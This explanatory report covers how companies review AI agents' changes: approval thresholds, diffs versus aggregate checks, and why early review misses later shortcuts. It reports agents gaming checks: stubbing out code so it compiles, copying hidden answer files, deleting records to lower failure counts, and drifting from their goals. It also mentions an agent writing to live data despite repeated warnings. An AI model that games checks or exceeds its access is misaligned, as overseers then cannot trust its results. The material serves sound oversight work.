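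Monitoring an agent while it works leaves more time to stop it, but the person watching needs to know what to look for. The laboratory's lead researcher used a plot of a fly's left and right front legs, which move alternately when the fly walks. The plot quickly reveals some errors but can miss others. For example, one of the laboratory's programming languages counts from zero and another from one, and an agent that doesn't adjust for this can shift every label by one video frame while the code still runs and the plot still looks plausible.

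*Steering* means setting instructions and limits before the agent starts. The team debated how much of the scientific method to spell out. With brief instructions, the agent had to make more assumptions and did slightly worse in one small experiment. Detailed instructions cost more to run and could "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent's ability. A company that only wants the work done doesn't need to worry about giving away the solution, but someone still has to predict what the agent will get wrong. Limits on access require less foresight. If the agent had been unable to write to Lemkin's live data, he would not have needed to warn it eleven times.

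### A rule for choosing

A company should require approval beforehand when the expected irrecoverable loss exceeds the cost of waiting:

fault probability × loss that undoing would not recover > cost of waiting

The cost of waiting includes the delay and the reviewer's time. Reviewers miss some faults, so a more exact version multiplies the left side by the probability that a reviewer detects a fault. The table uses the earlier figure of 60 percent for this probability and assumes that waiting costs one unit per change.

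| Change | Fault probability | Irrecoverable loss | Loss that approval averts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, no usable backup | 10% | 1,000 | 60 | Approve first |
| Deletion, undoing recovers 95% of the loss | 10% | 50 | 3 | Approve first |
| Deletion, undoing recovers 99% of the loss | 10% | 10 | 0.6 | Let it run |
| Code change, nothing recoverable | 2% | 10 | 0.12 | Let it run |
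| Record correction, nothing recoverable | 0.1% | 1 | 0.0006 | Let it run |

A good backup can reduce the expected loss from a deletion more than a reviewer's approval can. With neither, the expected loss is 100 units. Approval alone lowers it to 40, a backup that recovers 95 percent of the loss lowers it to 5, and the two together lower it to 2.

When one instruction alters thousands of records, the company should apply the rule to the whole instruction. It should also use the actual cost of waiting, which could be very high when the change would fix a payment page that is down.

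Other authors reach similar conclusions without the arithmetic. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it warrants beforehand. *Parallax* (2026) recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems, such as sending emails.

### When people misjudge reversibility

One objection to the rule is that people are poor judges of what they can undo. Lemkin thought a recoverable deletion was permanent, and Wikidata's users tried to undo batches with a tool that no longer worked. Specialists disagree as well. Sufi rated 148 tools for reversibility, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. These ratings matched the project's own draft ratings for only 75 tools. Sufi rated 67 tools as less reversible than in the draft and six as more reversible. Neither set of ratings is known to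 be correct, so the differences don't give an error rate.

Reversibility can also depend on details that aren't clear from a tool's name. Waghmare and Sufi typed into a plain text box on a web page, closed the tab and restored it. The unsaved text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

Treating every change as irreversible would create too many approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack. A gate that required approval for every action except the restorable ones would have interrupted the runs 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, which risks approval fatigue.

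A company can test whether agents' changes can be undone. Each month it could take some past changes of each kind, undo them on a branch, and record how long this took, what failed to come back and what later work was lost. Until a kind of change passed this test, the company would treat it as irreversible and require approval beforehand, because an unnecessary approval request causes a delay, while a failed backup can mean losing a whole table.

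A few successful tests do not justify dropping approval for the most damaging changes. If restoring a deleted table failed 3 percent of the time, 30 tests would still all succeed about 40 percent of the time. With a 10 percent fault rate and a loss of 1,000 units, the expected loss would be 3 units per deletion. Approval would avert 1.8 of them, more than the one unit lost by waiting, so the company should keep requiring approval before a table is deleted.

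## Daily diffs and aggregate effects

Someone has to notice a fault before it can be undone. Reviewers can look for faults by reading each day's diffs or by measuring the combined effect of all the changes. A diff shows exactly what changed and where, so a reviewer who finds a problem in one knows which change caused it. Measuring aggregate effects, such as a drop in daily revenue, can reveal harm that no single diff shows, but it doesn't identify the change responsible.

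Suppose the invented company sells a million items a day at about £1 each. Its daily revenue averages £1 million with a standard deviation of £10,000, so it falls between £990,000 and £1,010,000 on about two days in three. In one week the agent makes three mistakes. It records one customer's £50 refund as £500. It rounds the prices of all 2,000 products, which include fractions of a penny, down to whole pence. It also edits the rule that charges a £10 late fee on the last day of the month, dropping the condition that the customer must owe money, so the fee will also apply to the 30,000 customers who owe nothing.

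| Mistake | In the diff | In daily revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong refund among 10,000 changes | An extra zero on one line | A single drop of £450, or 0.045 standard deviations |
| 2,000 prices rounded down | Less than a penny off each price | £5,000 lower every day, or half a standard deviation |
| Late fee without its condition | One missing condition | Nothing until month's end, then a jump of £300,000 |

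A refund with an extra zero is visible only in the diff. A reviewer who compares the refund with the customer's letter will find the error, but a random sample of 300 changes will probably not include that refund.

A reviewer would probably approve any one of the roundings, because few people would object to £1.347 becoming £1.34. Together, the roundings take an average of half a penny off each of a million sales a day, or over £1.8 million a year. But the daily total falls so little that a manager could easily mistake the drop for ordinary variation.

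The late-fee diff contains the whole mistake from the first day, but to see it the reviewer has to work out what the change will do at the end of the month. Daily revenue stays normal for weeks and then jumps by 30 standard deviations. The jump is obvious, but by then 30,000 customers have been wrongly charged. The company could catch the mistake sooner by running the month-end job on a branch of the data with the date set forward.

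### Edits that build on earlier edits

These cases treat each mistake separately, but an agent often works on files it has already altered. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how errors build up over such repeated edits. The three Microsoft researchers had 19 language models edit real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Their DELEGATE-52 benchmark contains 310 sets of documents, each with five to ten possible editing tasks.

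Every task comes with an instruction to reverse it. In one, the model splits a charity's ledger into a file for each category of expense, then merges the files back into a single ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original, so the researchers could score the result without writing a correct answer for each edit. They chained ten round trips, or 20 interactions, each starting from the output of the last.

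Each field has its own scoring program. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares them with the original. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg has no effect.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
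| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 71.5% |

The best three models lost about 25 percent of the content on this measure, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50 percent. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors, so a check that only counted records would have missed much of the damage. Python code was the main exception, since 17 of the 19 models completed all 20 interactions with almost no loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top model, reached the researchers' standard of 98 percent in only 11 of the 52 fields.

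Most of the damage came from a few large failures. Laban and colleagues concluded that round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80 percent of the total loss. The share was 81 percent for GPT 5.4 and higher for every other model. This is a good argument for checking each step. Catching every large failure by GPT 5.4 and redoing those steps properly would have reduced its loss from 28.5 points to about 5.

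Those failures would be harder to catch in ordinary work than in the benchmark, where the researchers know what the document should look like after each round trip. The models also had the most trouble with tasks that rearrange a whole document, such as splitting and merging. If a ledger is split into a dozen files, an ordinary diff marks nearly every line as removed from one place and added in another, so a reviewer could easily miss an altered amount. A program that matched the entries by date and payee would be better at catching the change.

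Checking only the latest step also gives a poor indication of the final result. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions, at 91.5 and 91.1. If each had kept losing the same proportion in every round trip, they would have finished at about 41 and 39, but they finished at 48.3 and 64.1. After the first round trip, large failures had affected 14.9 percent of GPT 5's runs and 18.5 percent of Kimi's, but by the end they had affected a smaller share of Kimi's runs than of GPT 5's.

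A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one treats any earlier damage as correct. Comparing each version with the starting state avoids this. The invented company could keep a copy of its customer table from the first of the month, randomly sample the records that have changed since, and ask for a reason for each difference, such as a letter from the customer. A record that the agent has edited five times then needs only one comparison, and a wrong value left by the second edit still shows up as a difference after the fifth.

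### How far the benchmark applies

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and had to write out each document in full, so they could damage parts they had no reason to touch. An agent that updates one row of a database doesn't run that risk. Laban and colleagues also tested four models with tools for reading and writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of 6 points, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. But the researchers describe this set-up as basic, and GPT 5.4 edited documents by running code only 45 percent of the time. It wrote files out itself 49 percent of the time, so much of the original risk remained. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that a short program could finish, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where tools would help most.

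Other features of the test probably make it too easy. The documents were short, at 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the instructions left nothing to clarify. When the researchers varied document length, each extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT 5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. Irrelevant files in the model's context also did more harm as the work went on. After 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score had dropped below 60.

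A round trip also requires a reverse edit, which people rarely ask for, and a mistake in either direction counts against the model. The 25 percent figure therefore isn't an estimate of how much an agent would damage a company's records in 20 tasks.

The results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 on this test in the 16 months between the GPT 4o version and GPT 5.4, which dates from March 2026. Later models, such as the Claude Fable 5 that Bun's developer used for the port described below, may well do better. The reasons for checking both the latest step and the total change since the start don't depend on the exact score.

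### Checks on the whole

An *invariant* is a statement that must stay true whatever the agent changes, such as that debits equal credits. A program can test it on every record, so it catches violations that a sample could miss. If the company requires that no refund exceed what the customer paid, a £500 refund on a £50 order fails the test without anyone reading the diff.

Invariants catch only errors that break a rule someone thought to write down. A wrong postcode may still be a valid postcode for another street. The agent from the first section cleared a list of mismatched invoices by posting balancing entries, so a check that debits equal credits would not have caught it.

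*Reconciliation* compares the company's records with a source that somebody else keeps, such as a bank statement. It works well for missing or duplicate payments. But it wouldn't catch the rounded prices, because customers pay the amount on the invoice, so the bank statement matches the ledger. The other source has to show what should have happened, and it has to date from before the agent's change could affect it. For prices, that could be the price list the company last agreed with its customers.

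If a company ignores any difference under a penny, all 2,000 roundings pass. Adding up a batch's diffs takes almost no reading time and reveals a bias that a reader of individual diffs would miss. With ordinary rounding, some prices go up and others go down, so 2,000 changes should nearly cancel, typically leaving a total within about 13p of zero. Always rounding down gives a total of about £10, or 77 times as much. The company could calculate this on the day of the change, before it sold anything at the new prices.

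*Comparison with untouched data* can be exact. An agent told to correct addresses should not change any invoices, so a program can compare the invoices before and after and report any difference. This would catch the kind of accidental damage that DELEGATE-52 measures when the damage spreads beyond the records the agent was supposed to edit.

Gradual release also leaves some customers untouched for comparison. Suppose the company applies the rounded prices to a random half of its customers, and that half then brings in £2,500 a day less than the other. Weather, holidays and the day of the week affect both halves alike, so the difference between them may vary much less than total revenue does. If the difference has a standard deviation of £2,500, the shift is one standard deviation instead of half of one.

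When a change shouldn't alter results, the company can replay old work, such as by running yesterday's orders through both sets of prices. Because the orders are identical, ordinary variation disappears and the £5,000 loss is easy to see. A replay can't reproduce how customers would respond to new prices, but that hardly matters for a change of half a penny.

### Small shifts that last

Some effects appear only in live totals, where a company has to distinguish a real shift from noise. The simplest method is a *three-sigma alarm*, which goes off when one day's figure is more than three standard deviations from the average. The chance of a false alarm on any normal day is 0.0027, according to JMP, a statistics software vendor, which works out to one every 370 days on average. If revenue falls by half a standard deviation and stays there, the daily chance of an alarm rises only to about 0.0064,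 so the company would wait 155 days on average for the alarm to go off.

A *cumulative-sum chart* notices small shifts sooner because it remembers earlier days. To watch for a fall in revenue, the company keeps a running total:

today's total = max(0, yesterday's total + today's shortfall − *k*)

The shortfall is the distance below average in standard deviations, and it is negative when the day is above average. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary variation from building up in the total. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, *h*. A second total tracks rises in the same way. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

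If revenue is £985,000 on the first day, the shortfall is 1.5 and the total becomes 1.0. At £990,000 on the second day, the total rises to 1.5. At £1,003,000 on the third, it falls to 0.7. None of these days comes close to triggering a three-sigma alarm, but the total will eventually reach 5 if low days keep outweighing high ones.

The textbook gives the average number of days before an alarm for shifts of different sizes. The last column is for a chart whose total starts at half the limit, which makes it more sensitive just after a restart.

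| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-sigma alarm | Cumulative-sum chart | Cumulative-sum chart with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

For the rounded prices, the cumulative-sum chart would limit the loss to about £190,000 on average, compared with £775,000 for the three-sigma alarm, and it gives fewer false alarms. If the company used the split between customers to make the shift equal to one full standard deviation, the wait would fall to about 10 days. The three-sigma alarm detects shifts of three standard deviations or more faster than the ordinary cumulative-sum chart, so companies often run both. Running both produces more false alarms than either alone, at worst about one every 206 days.

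A shift this small calls for a lower allowance, *k*, than the usual 0.5. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university slides, explains that *k* should be half the shift the company wants to detect, so 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. With a shift of half a standard deviation, the average shortfall of 0.5 only equals the allowance, and the total reaches 5 through chance runs of larger shortfalls. Setting *k* to 0.25 would match the smaller shift, but the company would then need a higher limit to avoid extra false alarms.

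These averages also make both methods look better than they are. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* points out that such figures assume a known average and standard deviation, which companies rarely have. They also assume that days are independent, so a company that sells less on Sundays has to correct for that first. The wait for a particular shift can also be much longer than average. For one in ten shifts of this size, a three-sigma alarm would take almost a year or more to go off.

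False alarms also add up. A company that keeps 20 cumulative-sum charts, each with a false alarm every 465 days, will get a false alarm about every 23 days. If nobody has time to investigate them, staff will probably start dismissing alarms the way some users dismiss permission prompts.

### Tracing the cause by halving

Once a total has moved, someone has to find the change responsible. Suppose 2,000 changes went live overnight and one of them caused the problem. An engineer takes a branch of the data from before the batch, applies the first 1,000 changes in their original order, and checks whether the problem appears. If it does, the cause is among those 1,000, and the engineer next tests only the first 500; if it doesn't, the engineer tests the first 1,500. Each test halves the number of possible causes, so 11 tests are enough (2^11 = 2,048).

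Using live revenue to test each set of changes would be too slow. If each result took 38 days, 11 results would take well over a year. Replaying the same day's orders after each set of changes gives a result as soon as the calculation finishes.

The test also has to be reliable, since one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. If each test is right 95 percent of the time, all 11 will be right only 57 percent of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 92 percent but takes 33 tests. That calculation assumes the errors are independent, but a test that is wrong because it always uses the wrong currency will be wrong all three times.

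Halving works best when a problem has a single cause. If there are two, the engineer can find one, remove it and start again. If two changes are harmful only in combination, applying them in order identifies the later one, though the earlier one may be what needs fixing.

No single change causes the loss from the rounded prices. If all the products sell equally well, the first 1,000 changes account for £2,500 of the daily loss, and the first 500 account for £1,250. An engineer who sees the loss shrink in proportion to the number of changes should stop halving the set and read the instruction that produced them all. It often makes sense to start with the instructions. If the 2,000 changes came from five instructions, at most three tests will identify the bad one.

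### Data the agent cannot alter

None of these checks works if the agent can alter the data they use. If the company counts unmatched invoices in a table that the agent edits, deleting an invoice lowers the count just as much as finding its payment does.

A simple mistake can cause the same problem, even if the agent takes no shortcut. A company might calculate its expected revenue by multiplying sales by the prices in its price table, then compare the result with the money it received. After the agent rounds the prices down, the check still passes every day because both figures depend on those prices and fall by the same £5,000.

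The company therefore needs some data that the agent cannot change, even if it can read it, such as the bank's own file of payments or a copy of the price table from before the batch. The agent must also be unable to change the program that calculates the measure or the limit that triggers an alarm, because changing either has the same effect as changing the data. Meta's rule that a person must see changes to its testing infrastructure serves the same purpose for code.

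Storing figures in a separate database doesn't guarantee that they are independent of the agent. If the agent's table feeds a reporting database every night, the reports repeat the agent's mistakes, however tightly the company controls access to that database. Someone has to trace each figure back to where it was first recorded and check whether the agent can write there.

### The port of Bun to Rust

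A large rewrite in May 2026 used both kinds of check. Jarred Sumner, the developer of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, had Claude translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) gives his own account in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published in July. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of one of its models. The rewrite took 11 days and added just over a million lines, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once.

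Two more copies of Claude reviewed each individual change. They saw the diff without the author's reasoning and were told to assume that the code was wrong. For example, they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner read a lot of the old and new code side by side, though not all million lines, and checked that the reviewers were finding real discrepancies. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

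To test the whole program, he relied on Bun's existing tests, which are written in a third language, TypeScript, and could run unchanged on both versions. On one version of Linux, the suite contained 60,624 tests that made nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he confirmed himself that they were running.

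That last step mattered because the agents had already taken a shortcut on a weaker measure. When Sumner asked for all the code to compile, they lowered the error count by replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. He had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the practice stopped within hours.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), and the team has since fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, a Zig assertion, which checks that something is true, always runs the code inside it. A similar-looking Rust assertion is left out of the version that users receive, and one of these contained a step the program needed. A reviewer comparing the two files would see matching lines, and the step still ran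 in the debug version.

Another regression should have been easier to find in the diff. The agents left in a temporary value, marked as a stand-in in a comment, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests passed, but some real projects were big enough to hit the new limit. Like the late-fee rule, the fault had an effect only under particular conditions.

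Measuring repeated builds revealed a memory leak too small to matter in a single run. The old version of Bun failed to release about 3 MB of memory each time it built a project. After 2,000 builds in a row, it was using 6,745 MB, compared with 609 MB for the new version.

A guide from Anthropic (2026), based on this port and others, recommends testing the tests by running them on the original program to confirm that they pass, then on deliberately broken code to confirm that they fail. Planting faults to measure how many a reviewer catches applies the same idea. The guide also describes how Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic's Labs team, moved a program from Python to TypeScript without a suitable test suite. He had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results, and a final check compared the output of every command. Claude then wrote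 a larger set of tests and ran it overnight four times, which revealed small faults outside the seven scenarios.

Aggregate checks work unusually well for a port because the old program gives the right answer for any input. The invented company can use its old billing code the same way when the agent reorganises that code without meaning to change any bills. A new discount is supposed to change the results, so the old code can't supply the right answers and a person has to decide whether the changes are correct.

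### Quality over several quarters

Tests on the day of a merge can't show whether a system becomes harder to keep running as agents' changes pile up. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* offers some evidence from the company's own records. Honeycomb averaged about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, compared with 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second, when it was merging about 2.5 times as many changes as before. This isn't a controlled study, and incidents are only one sign of code quality.

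In the first quarter, Honeycomb's incidents rose to 1.7 times their old level while changes rose to 2.5 times theirs, which looked like good news. In the second, incidents reached 2.9 times the old level, although changes stayed roughly flat after allowing for some unusual weeks. If incidents grew in line with changes, Honeycomb could expect about 46 a quarter, typically give or take about 7 by chance. The first quarter was well below 46 and the second was slightly above it. The two quarters total 85 incidents against an expected 92, which is consistent with an unchanged risk per change. A manager who loosened review after the first quarter would have been relying on a low incident rate that didn't last.

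Honeycomb reports no spectacular failure, such as a deleted database, and credits safeguards that limit how far any fault can spread. It also says it can't isolate AI as a cause because it hired engineers and reorganised its work over the same period. The totals can't separate these effects, so Honeycomb would have to trace each incident to the change behind it and compare the rates for agents and people. Even that comparison would be unreliable because AI labels are missing from its version history.

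### When one method is enough

Reading diffs is enough when there are few changes, any harm would come from a single change rather than several combined, and the reviewer can judge each change from its diff and the original request. For example, when a change gives an employee access to the payroll, the reviewer needs to know only who the employee is and why they need access.

Aggregate checks can handle nearly all of the review when a single fault does little harm, the company can undo it, and the agent can't alter the data the check uses. The 9,000 weekly record corrections meet the first two conditions, and a protected copy of the old records can meet the third. The company would still want its random reserve of 60 readings to find mistakes that no check covers.

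Changes to code and business rules usually need both a reading of the edit and a check of its aggregate effect. One edit to a discount rule can affect thousands of invoices, and it may do nothing until a particular date. A reviewer should read the edit, replay last month's orders through the old and new rules, and run the month-end job on a branch. For bulk edits to prices or credit limits, a person should read the instruction and a program should add up the differences. At the invented company, spending an hour a week on these checks would replace six code readings, which together would have prevented only 0.72 units of loss.

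The two methods will sometimes give different results. If a total moves and every diff looks right, the company should hold the batch and start halving it. If a reviewer finds a harmful change and no total has moved, the company should fix it and then check whether any of its totals could have detected it. If none could, reading diffs is the only protection against that kind of fault, and the company shouldn't cut back on it just because the totals are steady.

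## Why early review can miss later shortcuts

Good early results also tempt companies to cut back on review. Suppose reviewers read several hundred of an agent's changes in its first weeks and find nothing wrong. The company may then read fewer changes or widen the agent's write access. But the agent may later take shortcuts it never took in those weeks, and reviewers may have missed some in the early changes.

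### Shortcuts, errors and permitted simplifications

Every night, the invented company runs a program that checks its customer records for missing or impossible values. One night 400 records fail, and a manager tells the agent to reduce that number. The manager wants accurate records, but the program only counts failures, and the agent can lower the count in several ways.

| What the agent does | Effect on the records | What it is |
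|---|---|---|
| Finds the customer's letter and enters the right postcode | The record is correct | The intended work |
| Misreads the letter and enters a valid postcode for another street | The record is wrong | An error |
| Deletes the failing record | The customer is missing | A shortcut |
| Deletes the failing record because it duplicates a sound one, as company rules allow | Nothing is lost | A permitted simplification |

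The count falls in all four cases. An agent that misreads letters would make about as many mistakes without the nightly check, but deleting a customer's record only lowers the count. Shortcuts therefore tend to appear where passing a check is easier than doing the work, and they make the agent's results look better than they are.

The diffs of the two deletions could look identical. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to know that the company allows the deletion of duplicates, and then check whether each deleted record was one. If the company has no rule about duplicates, reasonable people may disagree about whether the deletion was a shortcut.

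Researchers usually call shortcuts *reward hacking*. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls them cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task disallows. A reviewer can apply that definition without knowing why the agent took the shortcut.

A shortcut can produce the right answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain entries. The search takes about eight steps, but in one run o3 found a file of ready-made answers, which the task hadn't mentioned, and copied them in two steps. The answers were correct, so a reviewer who checked only the output would have found nothing wrong. At a company, the same shortcut would give wrong answers as soon as the file was out of date.

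### What the early weeks have to prove

A manager who argues that later weeks will be clean because the first weeks were assumes that the tasks, the agent and its working conditions will stay the same. The manager also assumes that the reviewers have read enough changes and would have recognised a shortcut if they had read one.

The company itself often changes the tasks. A careful company starts a new agent on work that is easy to check, such as correcting postcodes, and moves it on to discount rules once that has gone well. At that point, the agent's clean record covers only postcodes. Good conduct in one setting also does not reliably carry over to another. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in text-based games and used a program to detect when a model took one. GPT-5.4 never opened a file containing the solution, but it exploited planted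 bugs in the game's code in seven of 25 runs (28 percent).

The agent changes when its supplier releases a new model, when somebody rewrites its instructions, or when it consults notes it has kept on past work. A reviewer who sees only the diffs may not know about these changes.

An agent's working conditions include what it can read and change, and which checks its work must pass. Thaman tested 13 models in an ordinary workspace, where they could reach the scoring files, and in a locked-down one. The models took shortcuts in 6.5 percent of ordinary cases and 0.8 percent of locked-down ones, while completing about 83 percent of tasks in both. A company that tests an agent in a locked-down copy of its system and then gives it access to the real system could therefore see many more shortcuts from the same agent on the same tasks.

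Even if all of this stays the same, the reviewers may have read too few changes. By the rule of three, if they find no shortcuts in 300 changes, the shortcut rate could still be as high as 1 percent, or 100 shortcuts in a week's 10,000 changes.

The last premise is false when a shortcut looks like good work. Suppose the agent fills in every missing postcode with the company's office postcode. The postcode is valid, and each diff looks like an ordinary correction. A reviewer would notice only by comparing a record with the customer's letter, or by opening several of these records and seeing the same postcode in each.

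A manager who is 90 percent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 59 percent sure that all five hold. If one is false, the later weeks may still go well, but the early weeks are no longer good evidence that they will.

### When the work gets harder

A shift in the tasks is enough to undermine early review, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose each change the agent makes is one task, and it takes a shortcut in 2 percent of hard tasks and never in easy ones. Hard tasks make up 1 percent of its early work and 30 percent of its later work. Reviewers read 500 randomly chosen changes from each period.

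| | Early work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that are hard | 1% | 30% |
| Shortcut rate across all tasks | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Shortcuts in 10,000 changes | 2 | 60 |
| Average number in 500 readings | 0.1 | 3 |
| Chance that 500 readings include at least one | 10% | 95% |
| Chance that reviewers recognise at least one | 6% | 84% |

The fifth row is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰, where *p* is the shortcut rate. The last row also accounts for the reviewers' 60 percent detection probability.

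The early reviewers would be right that shortcuts were rare. If reviewers never missed a shortcut, 500 clean readings would put an upper limit of 0.6 percent on the rate, and the true early rate is far below that. But the limit applies only to work with the same share of hard tasks. Only about five of the 500 readings cover hard tasks, and five clean results are compatible with a shortcut rate of up to 45 percent in such tasks. If 30 percent of later work is hard, shortcuts could affect up to 13.5 percent of that work overall.

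To lower the limit for hard tasks to 2 percent, the reviewers would need about 150 clean hard tasks. If one change in every 100 is a hard task, they would have to read about 15,000 random changes, which would take the invented company 50 weeks.

Experiments have shown that agents take more shortcuts when tasks are harder. Thaman gave the 13 models standard and hard versions of the same tasks. The hard versions had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but offered the same opportunities for shortcuts. Without shortcuts, the models needed a median of 12 steps for the standard versions and 23 for the hard ones.

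| Model | Shortcuts in standard tasks | Shortcuts in hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved much like the agent in the invented example. Thaman cautions that neither Claude model's rise is statistically significant on its own, and a score of zero on the standard tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3 percent. The rise across all 13 models is stronger evidence. If each model's rate were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all 13 rising would be about 1 in 8,000.

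Roth and colleagues found a similar pattern in three games, each with five levels of difficulty. Most of the five models they tested took shortcuts more often as the games got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses.

Longer work may have the same effect, but the evidence is weaker. Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps and saw shortcuts rise sharply at the fifth step. That is also the first step whose result the agent can't check, so the kind of step may matter more than the length of the chain. The average shortcut rate at that length was 8.1 percent, or only about five of the 65 chains Thaman ran.

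In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself, while hidden tests used several features together. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Most of the gap came from features that worked alone but failed together, which the researchers don't regard as deliberate. Deliberate exploits were rare, so the study mainly shows that visible tests overstate the quality of large programs.

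None of these studies followed a company, so it is still a conjecture that agents' work at real companies gets harder over time. But work can also get harder within a single instruction. The invented company's agent might first fix the 350 failing records for which it can find a letter. The other 50 have no letter, so the agent must either report that it can't fix them or take a shortcut. A reviewer who checked just the first 350 would see only sound corrections.

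*SWE-Marathon* (2026) examined agents on very long programming tasks and found that several attempts to cheat took 30 to 40 steps or more. A reviewer who read only the start of such a run could easily miss the cheating. Agents tried to cheat at least once in 15 of the 20 tasks examined, but no cheating run earned credit.

### Feedback and memory

An agent may learn from its feedback that a shortcut works. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds. The agent kept a memory of past conversations and customers' ratings, and the researchers tested it on ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The researchers found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds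 as a way to get high ratings.

Reviewers who read everything from the first 50 rounds would have found no sign of this habit because it hadn't started yet. This is the clearest case of a late start in these studies, but it comes from one simulation with an older model, and ten test requests are too few to measure a rate precisely.

In a larger experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which the agent's memory linked good ratings to actions that were bad for the customer or the business. Leading models chose such actions in more than 60 percent of cases, but never did so without the memory. The researchers wrote the memories to encourage this behaviour, so the result shows that it can happen, not how often it does.

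The hypothetical company could give its agent similar feedback by accident. If the agent lowers the failure count by deleting ten failing records, and a busy reviewer approves the batch without comment, the agent may record the deletions as a success in its notes.

Roth and colleagues had five models each play 20 series of ten Wordle games, with the answer to each game in a hidden file. The models remembered earlier games in the same series. Three of them opened the file, often for the first time only after several games, and the other two never did. Once a model had opened the file, it almost always did so again, partly because it no longer had to search for it. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model may sometimes open a file out of curiosity.

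The process that chooses among an agent's attempts can favour shortcuts too. In one *SpecBench* run, an agent had to write a compiler. An early attempt was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. A later attempt only looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97 percent of them and none of the hidden ones. The search program kept the later version because it ranked attempts by their visible score. A reviewer who checked only the early attempt would have found a genuine but unfinished compiler and missed the shortcut.

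Memory can also cause trouble early. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents in a simulated household that were tested every 20 steps to see how often harmful requests succeeded. Although the agents' memories came only from harmless tasks, their safety fell sharply in the early steps and then levelled off, and it declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. Early review could have caught most of the decline if it had included harmful requests. Reviewers who read only the agents' ordinary work might have seen nothing unusual.

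### Losing sight of the goal

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its original instructions as a task goes on. Drift is broader than taking shortcuts, because an agent that has drifted may work towards the wrong goal without taking any shortcuts.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, while using news articles and emails to push it towards the other goal. They scored drift from 0 to 1. When the goal was profit and was stated only briefly, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. More forceful instructions greatly reduced drift, and with them the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for over 100,000 tokens. The researchers found that drift was related to a growing tendency to repeat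 patterns from earlier in the run.

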